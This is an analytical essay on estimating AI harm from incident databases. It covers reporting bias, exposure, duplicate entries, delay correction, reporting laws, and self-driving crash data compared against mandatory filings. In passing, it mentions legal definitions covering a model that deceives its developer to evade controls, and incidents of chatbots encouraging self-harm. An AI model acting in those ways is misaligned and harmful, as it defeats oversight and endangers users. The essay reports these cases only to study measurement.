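Uncertainty about exposure makes little difference for small regions, because chance already limits what we can learn from them. For large regions, the excess needed to reach two standard deviations never drops below 2τ, or 40%, however many incidents we collect. A true excess of 20% would stay below one standard deviation unless we had better exposure data. If we could reduce τ to 0.05, A's excess would be back to 2.3 standard deviations.

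The analyst still has to choose τ. Mengesha and colleagues used their judgement to assign a factor of 1.5 to their exposure estimates, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.2. Where two independent measures of exposure exist, as for national chatbot use, the typical gap between them is a better guide, though it misses any error they share. The scatter of incident counts around expectation is not a suitable basis for estimating τ because it includes real differences in harm. A map that treated all of that scatter as exposure error would show very few anomalies.

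## How reporting effort enters the counts

We can estimate exposure from web traffic and user numbers. The reporting probability p is harder to estimate because nobody keeps a list of the failures that never reached a database.

An incident has to pass through six stages before it becomes an entry, and p is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If each chance is 70%, p is about 12%. If each rises to 80%, p is about 26%, and the count more than doubles without any change in harm.

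### Six stages at which an incident can be lost

Researchers have measured only some of these effects, so the last two columns are partly inference.

| Stage | What has to happen | Harms it favours | Places it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Sudden and visible ones, such as crashes | Places with well-monitored systems |
| Attribution | Someone connects it to AI | Failures of well-known AI products | Places with technical investigators |
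| Recording | Someone files a complaint or keeps a log | Dangerous or costly ones | Richer and better-educated areas |
| Disclosure | The record becomes public | Ones that lead to lawsuits or hurt investors | Countries with open courts and a free press |
| Capture | A database finds the public account | Dramatic stories | English-speaking countries |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Single events with clear victims | Little direct effect |

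Even companies that want to detect failures miss many of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Other harms are much harder to notice. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased program will probably never find out why.

Attribution often remains uncertain after an investigation, and Paeth and colleagues regard some of this as unavoidable. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a scam spreads on Facebook, news reports name Meta but rarely the tool that made the fake video. A company that distributes harmful content is therefore easier to count than one whose software produced it. Better deepfakes could lower p, because fewer victims would realise that AI was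 involved.

The best evidence on how recording varies by place comes from city services. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) measured how quickly residents report problems such as fallen trees. The reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times that in Queens, even after adjustment for the type of problem. Rates were also higher in denser areas and in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. The gaps may be larger for AI, since it takes more knowledge to complain about an algorithm than about a fallen tree.

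Companies disclose very little about their AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in their US securities filings. The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Naming a type of risk gives readers much less information than reporting an incident. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so the public record depends mostly on victims, courts and journalists.

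Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases are more likely to capture acute, dramatic events reported in English than chronic and diffuse harms. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of this coverage to the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor processes many more articles, but it relies on international outlets that the OECD considers reputable, so it could easily miss a harm that only a local paper covers.

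Capture can also produce more than one entry per event. The OECD attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and warns that its software is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. For this monitor, p is therefore better understood as the average number of entries per harmful event, which can exceed 1 for a famous case.

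Which events get counted depends on the definition of an incident and on who applies it. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They kept only events in which harm had occurred and combined the duplicates. The OECD monitor contributed 6,129 incidents that were not in the other two, although two months later it listed about 18,900 entries.

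### When collection effort changes

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a study on the database's own blog, attributes this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. The widely quoted growth of 50% a year to 2024 is measured from 2022, so an undercount that year would inflate it. At that rate, 100 incidents in 2022 would become 225 in 2024. If normal effort would have found 150 in 2022, the true growth would be 22% a year.

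Editors may since have filled some of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, but warns that the database keeps updating its figures for past years. Anyone calculating a trend should record when they downloaded the data.

In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older machine learning classifier with language models. It is still relabelling the earlier entries, so for now a long series may mix the two methods. The effect on the counts is unclear, but even a moderate one would matter. If the new classifier found 1.5 times as many incidents in the same news, a month with 200 expected incidents would have 300. That is seven standard deviations above the expected count, which would count as overwhelming evidence of a change under a surprise score.

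The relabelling could solve this problem. If the OECD published both the old and new labels for the same months, the ratio of the two counts would show how much the classifier had changed p. We could then multiply the old expected counts by that ratio. The AI Incident Database could do something similar by having its current editors search a sample of the news from 2022.

### Dividing by the volume of AI news

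The OECD monitor's monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326, according to Stanford HAI. In a conference talk that month, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their rate per AI news event was stable. According to the monitor's front page, however, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news.

Dividing by news volume can correct for changes in media attention. Let A be the amount of attention journalists pay to AI. Suppose that doubling A doubles both the chance that a harmful event is reported and the total amount of AI news. Then

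recorded incidents = E × λ × kA

all AI news events = cA

where k and c are constants. Dividing the first by the second gives (k/c) × E × λ. Attention cancels out, but exposure is still there, so the result follows the total amount of harm and not the harm per use.

Suppose that attention doubles, use triples and harm per use halves. The number of recorded incidents then triples (2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3). As a share of AI news, incidents rise by 50%, even though harm per use has halved. If use quadruples while the share stays level, harm per use must have fallen by three quarters.

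Even the correction for attention works only if coverage of incidents grows at the same rate as other AI news. It fails if journalists lose interest in ordinary chatbot errors but keep writing about AI companies' share prices.

Shares of incident coverage also need care, because a theme's share can fall while its count rises. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups incidents into 14 themes and sorts the themes by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. If privacy incidents rose from 20 out of 100 to 40 out of 400, their share would halve.

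### Why counts alone cannot separate harm from reporting

Suppose that the number of harmful events follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ, and that each event independently has a probability p of reaching the database. To record n incidents, there must have been some number k of harmful events, at least as large as n, of which exactly n were recorded. We add up the probabilities for every possible k:

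P(n) = Σ [ e^(−Eλ) (Eλ)ᵏ / k! ] × [ k! / (n! (k−n)!) ] pⁿ (1−p)^(k−n)

The first bracket is the Poisson probability of k harmful events. The rest is the binomial probability that n of them are recorded. The k! cancels. If we write j for the number of unrecorded events, k − n, we can move everything that does not depend on j outside the sum:

P(n) = e^(−Eλ) (Eλp)ⁿ / n! × Σ [Eλ(1−p)]ʲ / j!

The remaining sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is the standard series for e^(Eλ(1−p)). Multiplying the two exponentials leaves

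P(n) = e^(−Eλp) (Eλp)ⁿ / n!

The number of reported incidents follows a Poisson distribution with mean Eλp, where E is exposure, λ is the harm rate and p is the reporting probability. Because λ and p appear only as a product, doubling one and halving the other leaves the probability of every possible count unchanged.

A chatbot with 20 harmful events per million users, one in ten of which reaches the database, looks the same as a chatbot with 10, one in five of which does, because both produce two recorded events per million users. Collecting more counts would not change the odds between them, so neither Bayesian surprise nor any other score based only on counts and exposure can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for city service requests.

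Once we have removed duplicates and false entries, counts set a lower limit on harm, because p cannot exceed 1. In principle, we could also estimate p from the counts if harmful events followed a different distribution. For example, if exactly the same number occurred every month, the variance of the recorded counts would be 1 − p times their mean. But real incident counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, not less, so in practice we need information from outside the counts to estimate p.

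### Repeated reports of the same incident

Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate reporting rates from duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists. If residents report independently, the number of later reports shows how quickly they report that kind of problem.

Suppose that reports of an existing problem arrive at a rate of ρ (rho) per day. For each problem, we start the clock at the first report and stop it when the city inspects the site or a fixed period ends. The estimate is

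ρ = total number of repeat reports / total days of observation

If 100 fallen branches give 800 days of observation and 40 repeat reports, ρ is 0.05 per day, and the first report takes an average of 20 days. The chance that someone reports a branch that lies there for T days is

p = 1 − e^(−ρT)

A fallen branch that lies on the ground for 30 days has a 78% chance of being reported. In a neighbourhood with a third of the reporting rate, the chance is 39%. If both neighbourhoods had the same number of fallen branches, the first would appear to have twice as many.

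Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago. In New York they removed repeat reports by the same person, and they checked their estimates against storms because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

The AI Incident Database also links several reports to one incident, but the method would give absurd results there. According to Abraham and colleagues, the database had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, or 4.4 reports per incident. If reports of every incident arrived independently and at the same average rate, about 1.3% of incidents would have no reports, so the database would contain almost 99% of all AI incidents. Yet for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries and estimated 4 million harmful responses.

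The calculation fails because news reports are not independent. One article leads other outlets to cover the same story, and a few famous incidents receive dozens of reports while most harm receives none. Both effects make the database look more complete than it is. The method would suit complaints sent directly to a developer or regulator, since most users would not know that others had complained.

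### Overlap between databases

Capture–recapture was developed to count wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what proportion of a second catch is marked. For incidents, two databases replace the two catches.

Suppose that database 1 has 60 incidents of some kind, database 2 has 40, and 12 are in both. Database 2 has therefore found 12 of the 60 incidents in database 1, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.2 = 200. In general,

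estimated total = (number in database 1 × number in database 2) / number in both

Together the databases contain 88 different incidents, so they have missed about 112. The combined reporting probability is 44%.

This assumes that being in one database does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that dependence between lists is the method's known weakness, and that we can't estimate the total without an assumption we can't test with the data.

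AI incident databases break the assumption because they draw on the same news. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 100 prominent and 900 obscure, and each of two databases has a 50% chance of including any given prominent incident and a 1% chance of including any given obscure one. Each database would contain about 59 incidents, with about 25 in common, and the formula would give a total of 139. That estimate would account fairly well for the prominent incidents but miss nearly all the obscure ones.

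Failing to match records of the same incident has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If we missed 3 of the 12 shared incidents in the first example, the estimated total would rise from 200 to 267. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, warns that the same event may appear in several repositories, or twice in one. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged dataset would be a good starting point. But because the repositories share sources, I expect that even with perfect matching, the estimate would be closer to a minimum than to the true total.

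### Media attention and reporting delays

Another approach is to include a measure of media attention in the model. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the monthly level of Google searches for the word. In effect, they assume that

p = p₀ × e^(b × attention)

where b measures how strongly reporting responds to attention. The counts can help us estimate b, but p₀ is inseparable from the harm rate for the reason given above. The method can therefore correct for changes in reporting, but it cannot reveal how much harm goes unreported.

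It also assumes that attention affects reporting but that harm doesn't affect attention. A wave of real deepfake scams would lead more people to search for "deepfake". The model could then attribute the extra incidents to publicity and remove a genuine increase. A better measure would be an event that changes journalists' attention but neither results from the harm nor affects it, such as an election that crowds out technology news. Elections would therefore be a poor choice for political deepfakes.

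Delays are easier to correct. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of self-driving vehicle incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the event. If the delays followed an exponential distribution, the share that had arrived after d days would be

F(d) = 1 − e^(−d/170)

Of the incidents that are eventually recorded, 41% are recorded within 90 days and 88% within a year. If we eventually expect 20 recorded incidents from a particular week, we should expect about 8 after 90 days. An analyst who compared those 8 with the full 20 would see a drop of 2.7 standard deviations and might conclude that the cars had become safer.

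For a surprise map, the simplest correction is to multiply the expected count by F(d). This keeps the recorded count as a whole number and preserves its Poisson distribution. The correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, so it will go wrong if a database gains editors or its editors clear a backlog. It also corrects only for late reports, so incidents that never reach the database will still be missing.

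### Bounds on reporting bias

Even if we cannot estimate p, we can calculate how wrong an assumed value would have to be to change a conclusion. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest two statistical methods for incident databases. Charles Manski's bounds give the range of answers that remain possible when we don't know how the missing cases differ from the observed ones. Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden bias would have to be to explain a result.

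In a simple model, if a region has R times the expected number of recorded incidents and its reporting probability is q times the normal one, its harm rate is R/q times normal. In the worked example, region A had 240 incidents when we expected 200, so R is 1.2. Suppose experts agree that the reporting probability in A could be from 20% below normal to 25% above it. The harm rate is then between 0.96 and 1.5 times normal, even before we allow for chance, so we can't say whether it is above normal.

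For a region with five times the expected number of incidents and enough cases to rule out chance, the same range of q gives a harm rate of 4 to 6.25 times normal. That region deserves investigation whatever the exact value of q. A surprise map could therefore show each region's score at both ends of the plausible range and colour only the regions that are anomalous at both.

Someone has to choose the range, and experts may disagree about it. But this method seems the most useful for most AI incident data today, because comparing similar countries or products requires only the relative difference in reporting. It is much less useful for estimating absolute harm, because if p could be one in ten or one in a million, the estimated number of harmful events could vary by a factor of 100,000.

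Abraham and colleagues conclude that models which correct for delays, exposure and media attention are inadequate by themselves, and want expert panels to use them as one source of evidence. Experts may know a technology well, but they also have trouble detecting incidents that nobody reported. Mandatory reporting would address this problem more directly.

### Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

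A reporting law could bring p close to 1 for the events it covers, if companies detect those events and comply. The current laws cover few AI incidents, and none requires the authorities to publish the reports.

The EU's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some used in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporting deadline is 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

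This duty will produce little data for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, explains that an amendment has postponed the Act's obligations to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, which don't have to combine them.

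California's law, SB 53, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident". If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within a day. The definition has four parts:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury.
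- Harm from a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

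Most entries in the public databases would fall outside the California and New York laws. A fake investment advert would not qualify, and a chatbot that encouraged one person to harm themselves probably would not either. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. In November, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid reporting, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD monitor.

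Regulators could make these laws much more useful for surprise maps by publishing monthly totals for each type of incident and system, even if they kept the individual reports confidential. If a regulator received 200 reports of one type and a public database contained 30 of the same events, the database's reporting probability for that type would be about 15%. We could then use that figure in the expected count, as long as both sources used the same definition and companies had reported nearly every incident.

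## Checking news-based counts against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI that have both a reporting law and a natural unit of exposure, the mile. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Researchers can use these reports to check how closely a news-based count follows the actual number of collisions.

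Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving vehicle incidents, covered by 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database. The incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025. They compared the monthly counts from January 2019 onwards with 793 collision reports filed in California, roughly ten a month. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. Even if every incident in the database were a California collision, the probability of a collision appearing in the database would be only about 8%.

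### How closely the two records agree

The two series had a Pearson correlation of 0.123, on a scale from −1, where they move in exactly opposite directions, to 1, where they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for, here 1.5%. News can lag behind a crash, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest of the thirteen resulting correlations was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and even that was not statistically significant.

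Even a perfectly fair sample would have done poorly on this test. If California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database had an 8% chance of picking up each one whatever the circumstances, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4, because most of the variation in such small counts is due to chance. The actual correlation of 0.123 should therefore be compared with 0.4 rather than 1. It is still lower, so news coverage probably isn't a fair sample.

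The study also sorts each month into one of six risk phases, according to how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the database had no incidents, so its phase was "No Evidenced Occurrence", which never applied to the state's series. Leaving those months out raises κ to about 0.15, which is still very weak agreement. This estimate assumes that the state's phases are distributed in much the same way in the remaining months.

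Next, Abraham and colleagues looked for lasting changes in the level of each series. They used PELT, the algorithm from their deepfake study, which adds a penalty for each break so that it ignores small fluctuations. It found these breaks:

- AI Incident Database: February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024.
- California filings: April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024.

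Two of the database's three breaks match the state's exactly, but this could be chance. Every date on the list is a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software probably tested only every fifth month. With so few possible dates, two or more matches would occur by luck about a quarter of the time.

The last comparison used mileage, which was available from December 2020 to November 2024. The database had 39 incidents in that period and the companies drove 23.4 million miles, giving 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, but chance could easily explain the slope (p = 0.274). The p-value implies a 95% range from a fall of 0.065 a month to a rise of 0.019, so the trend could be in either direction.

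### Limits of the comparison

California's filings are a good record of collisions in general, but not of serious harm. The state's rule covers property damage of any amount, so many filings describe extremely minor incidents, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A news database that included every serious injury but left out minor collisions would therefore do badly against this benchmark. Abraham and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with injury collisions alone.

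The database's incidents also come from several places, while the collisions and miles are all from California. The incidents vary in kind too, and include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance software and a case in which a navigation app sent drivers towards a wildfire.

The mileage also seems incomplete. The state's monthly total in the study never exceeds 1.05 million miles, or 12.6 million a year, but the robotaxi company Waymo reported 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The state's figures probably cover testing but leave out much of Waymo's commercial service. If so, the true rate per mile fell faster than the study's rate.

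The paper describes the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. If the paper included 11 months after the incident data ended and counted them as having no incidents, that would have distorted both the correlation and κ.

### What this means for surprise scores

With so few incidents, a surprise score would take a very long time to notice a change. Suppose that the expected count halves from μ to μ/2 a month. The evidence for the lower rate, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, then grows each month by an average of

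μ − μ/2 − (μ/2) ln 2 = 0.153μ

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of about 3. We would reach that total in about two months with ten filings a month, but it would take about two years with 0.8 incidents a month, even if the reporting probability stayed constant. Mileage data would not shorten the wait, because they change the expected count but not the number of incidents we can learn from.

The reporting probability also changed. In October 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been filing six to eight collision reports a month, and this fell to almost none. But over the next six months the database's count rose by 0.37 standard deviations, or about two extra incidents in total. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage.

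A rise this small could be chance, but it shows how correcting for exposure can make a news-based count more misleading. Without Cruise's miles, the expected count would have fallen just as the recorded count rose. A surprise map might then have shown harm per mile increasing after a troubled fleet had left the road. Exposure data can't make up for collisions that the news never covered.

The study's six-state hidden Markov model would not help, because the monthly count takes only five values and each fitted state ends up representing a single value. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the model only to match their six phases. A surprise score based on its probabilities would mostly reflect that month's count.

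### Whether experts can do better

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can still learn from these records by reading them instead of counting them. They set aside the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and focus on California. They identify three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They conclude that experts can make well-grounded claims about risk by combining incident data with their own knowledge.

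The example supports the narrower claim that the first incident in a new city is good evidence that a company has started driving there. An analyst could use such an incident to decide when to look for new mileage data. But it is evidence about exposure, not the harm rate. To infer the harm rate from exposure, Abraham and colleagues assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which we would want to test with incident data. They accept that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

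They also already knew the outcome. In a better test, several experts who had not seen the collision filings would each use the records to date the changes independently. Cruise's exit was front-page news, so a less famous company would be a harder and more useful case.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports nationally since 2021. The current rules, in force since 16 June 2025, apply to about 110 companies. They distinguish between automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. In both cases the system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* set out what companies must report:

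| Type of crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | Not required |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | Not required |

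The previous rules covered every crash of an automated vehicle, however minor, so a chart with data from before and after June 2025 mixes two definitions. Any resulting drop in reports could look like an improvement in safety, just as the OECD's new classifier could make harm appear to change. The new rules also ended reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this, arguing that the department should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back.

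### Why company totals mislead

Even when reporting is mandatory, some companies report a larger share of their crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some manufacturers' cars transmit crash data almost immediately, while other manufacturers rely on owners to contact them. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 Level 2 crashes that meet the reporting criteria. If one learns of 95 and the other of 20, the first will look almost five times as dangerous, even though both obeyed the law. NHTSA warns that manufacturers with better data collection may therefore report more crashes.

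Robotaxi companies monitor their fleets closely, so detection is less of a problem for them, but their totals still need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started with 1,692 federal records of automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, such as the separate reports that General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise filed for each Cruise crash, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, were not on public roads or occurred while a human was driving, along with two that had unusable descriptions, leaving 736.

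They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, or might have. Only 22% passed.

| Company | Crashes | Possibly serious enough for a police report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

Waymo had 3.5 times as many crashes as Cruise, but only 1.8 times as many that might have warranted a police report. We can't tell from either figure which company was safer, because we don't know how far Cruise drove. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not.

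Nearly everyone accepts miles as the unit of exposure for self-driving cars, but most of the federal data have no public denominator. Santoro's description of self-driving cars as the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist is therefore true only of the unit. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after 16 crashes in Texas, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, which cannot be checked from the crash count alone.

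Waymo's record shows why crash counts should be divided by mileage. Its driverless cars had 16 possibly police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate per million miles fell from 1.75 to 1.18, although chance could explain a fall of that size. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles separated, which would also suit surprise scoring.

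### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95%.

The human benchmark is adjusted upward because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. For Waymo's true rate to match the adjusted benchmark, the company would have to be leaving more than four in five of its injury crashes unreported, which is hard to believe under a mandatory reporting rule.

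Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion, though they relied on Waymo's mileage figures. For crashes that people would normally report to the police, Waymo's rate up to 2024 was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Part of the gap in injuries arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk.

A difference this large is clear without Bayesian surprise, which is more useful for checking whether one of Waymo's cities differs from the rest. We estimate the number of injury crashes in each city by multiplying its published rate by its miles. The baseline for each city is Waymo's rate in the other four, with a prior of 0.8, and the rival is the "own rate" model from the earlier worked example, with a prior of 0.2.

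| City | Million miles | Injury crashes | Expected | Belief in baseline afterwards | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 67.3 | 72% | 0.03 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 55.9 | 94% | 0.11 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 41.1 | 48% | 0.36 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 14.5 | 85% | 0.01 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 5.8 | 86% | 0.02 |

Los Angeles is 41% above expectation and has by far the highest score. Atlanta is 21% above, but seven crashes are too few to be strong evidence. San Francisco scores higher than Phoenix only because its count confirms the baseline.

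The method is working as it should here, with well-measured exposure, a reporting probability close to 1 and enough crashes to learn from. But the result still depends on which crash rate we consider normal. Driving is harder in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, than in Phoenix, where it is 1.95. If we expect Waymo's rate to be the same fraction of the human rate in every city, and again estimate that fraction from the other four cities, the expected counts become 28 in Phoenix, 150 in San Francisco and 24 in Los Angeles, and belief in the baseline falls below 1% in all three.

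Phoenix's 52 crashes are 23% below expectation on the first baseline and 86% above it on the second. The first baseline shows where a Waymo mile is most likely to end in an injury, and the second shows where Waymo improves least on human drivers. Los Angeles stands out on both, so it would be the sensible place to start an investigation, even though its rate is 65% below the human benchmark.

Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. No collisions had been reported, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. A complete fix should have left no incidents,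 but almost a year had passed since the fix, so most of them could have happened in that time even if each encounter with a school bus had become much safer. To measure the improvement, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the fix. Total mileage is only a rough guide to that number.

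## Other statistics for finding unexpected counts

Statisticians were looking for unexpected counts long before surprise maps existed. Hospital inspectors use funnel plots, drug regulators use shrunken ratios, and epidemiologists use smoothed maps and scan statistics. Most of these methods start with a recorded count n and an expected count μ, as Bayesian surprise does, but use them differently. Errors in exposure and reporting therefore affect these methods too.

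### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each region's ratio of recorded to expected incidents, n/μ, against μ. Control limits on either side of the expected ratio of 1 form a funnel, because chance matters less as counts grow. The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the method for comparing hospitals in 2005. For a Poisson count, the limits are roughly

1 ± z/√μ

where z is 1.96 for the 95% limits and 3.09 for the 99.8% limits. Analysts often treat the first as a warning and the second as an alarm.

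In the worked example, region A had 240 incidents when we expected 200. Its ratio of 1.20 is above the warning limit of 1.14 but below the alarm limit of 1.22. Region B's ratio is exactly 1. Region C had 5 incidents when we expected 2, and its ratio of 2.5 is just above the approximate 95% limit of 2.39. But with exact Poisson limits, which suit small counts better, region C would need 6 incidents to exceed the 95% limit.

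Large counts cause a different problem. In a comparison of emergency readmissions, most English hospitals fell outside the 99.8% limits, because hospitals differ in many small ways that have little to do with the quality of care. The usual remedy is to add a term for these differences:

1 ± z√(1/μ + τ²)

We used the same term for errors in exposure, but here τ is the typical size of all the ordinary differences between regions. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from REF, Britain's assessment of university research, explains that the limits then stop narrowing and become almost parallel. If harm rates normally differ by about 10% between countries, A's 95% limit rises to 1.24 and its warning disappears.

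### Shrunken ratios and the information component

A funnel plot doesn't change the ratio, so C still appears at 2.5. Shrinkage pulls unreliable ratios towards 1. William DuMouchel used it in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) to look for "interestingly large" counts in a US database of suspected drug reactions. Tables of such counts can have millions of cells, most with 0 or 1 reports, so ranking the raw ratios would mostly pick out flukes.

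A simple version gives each region's true ratio a gamma prior with a mean of 1. With a gamma(10, 10) prior, which puts 90% of our belief between 0.54 and 1.57, the updated estimate is

shrunken ratio = (n + 10) / (μ + 10)

The effect is the same as adding ten incidents to both the recorded and the expected count. A's ratio barely changes, from 1.20 to 1.19. C's drops from 2.5 to 1.25, because the ten added incidents outnumber the two we expected. To decide which regions to flag, we use the 5% lower bound, the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding. It is 1.07 for A and 0.77 for C, so we flag A but not C.

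The information component, which Andrew Bate and colleagues introduced, is the logarithm of a similar ratio. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, uses a version with much weaker shrinkage:

IC = log₂ [ (n + 0.5) / (μ + 0.5) ]

lower bound = IC − 3.3 (n + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 (n + 0.5)^(−3/2)

An IC of 0 means the count matches expectation, and the usual rule is to flag a count if the IC's lower bound is above 0. The table compares the results with the surprise scores from the original three models.

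| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded / expected | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Shrunken ratio (90% interval) | 1.19 (1.07 to 1.32) | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.18) | 1.25 (0.77 to 1.82) |
| IC (lower bound) | 0.26 (0.05) | 0.00 (−0.37) | 1.14 (−0.42) |
| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 2.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Ranking by either lower bound gives the order A, B, C, the same as ranking by surprise. B ranks above C on the lower bounds only because we know its ratio more precisely, so the lower bounds are no better than surprise for deciding which of the two to investigate first.

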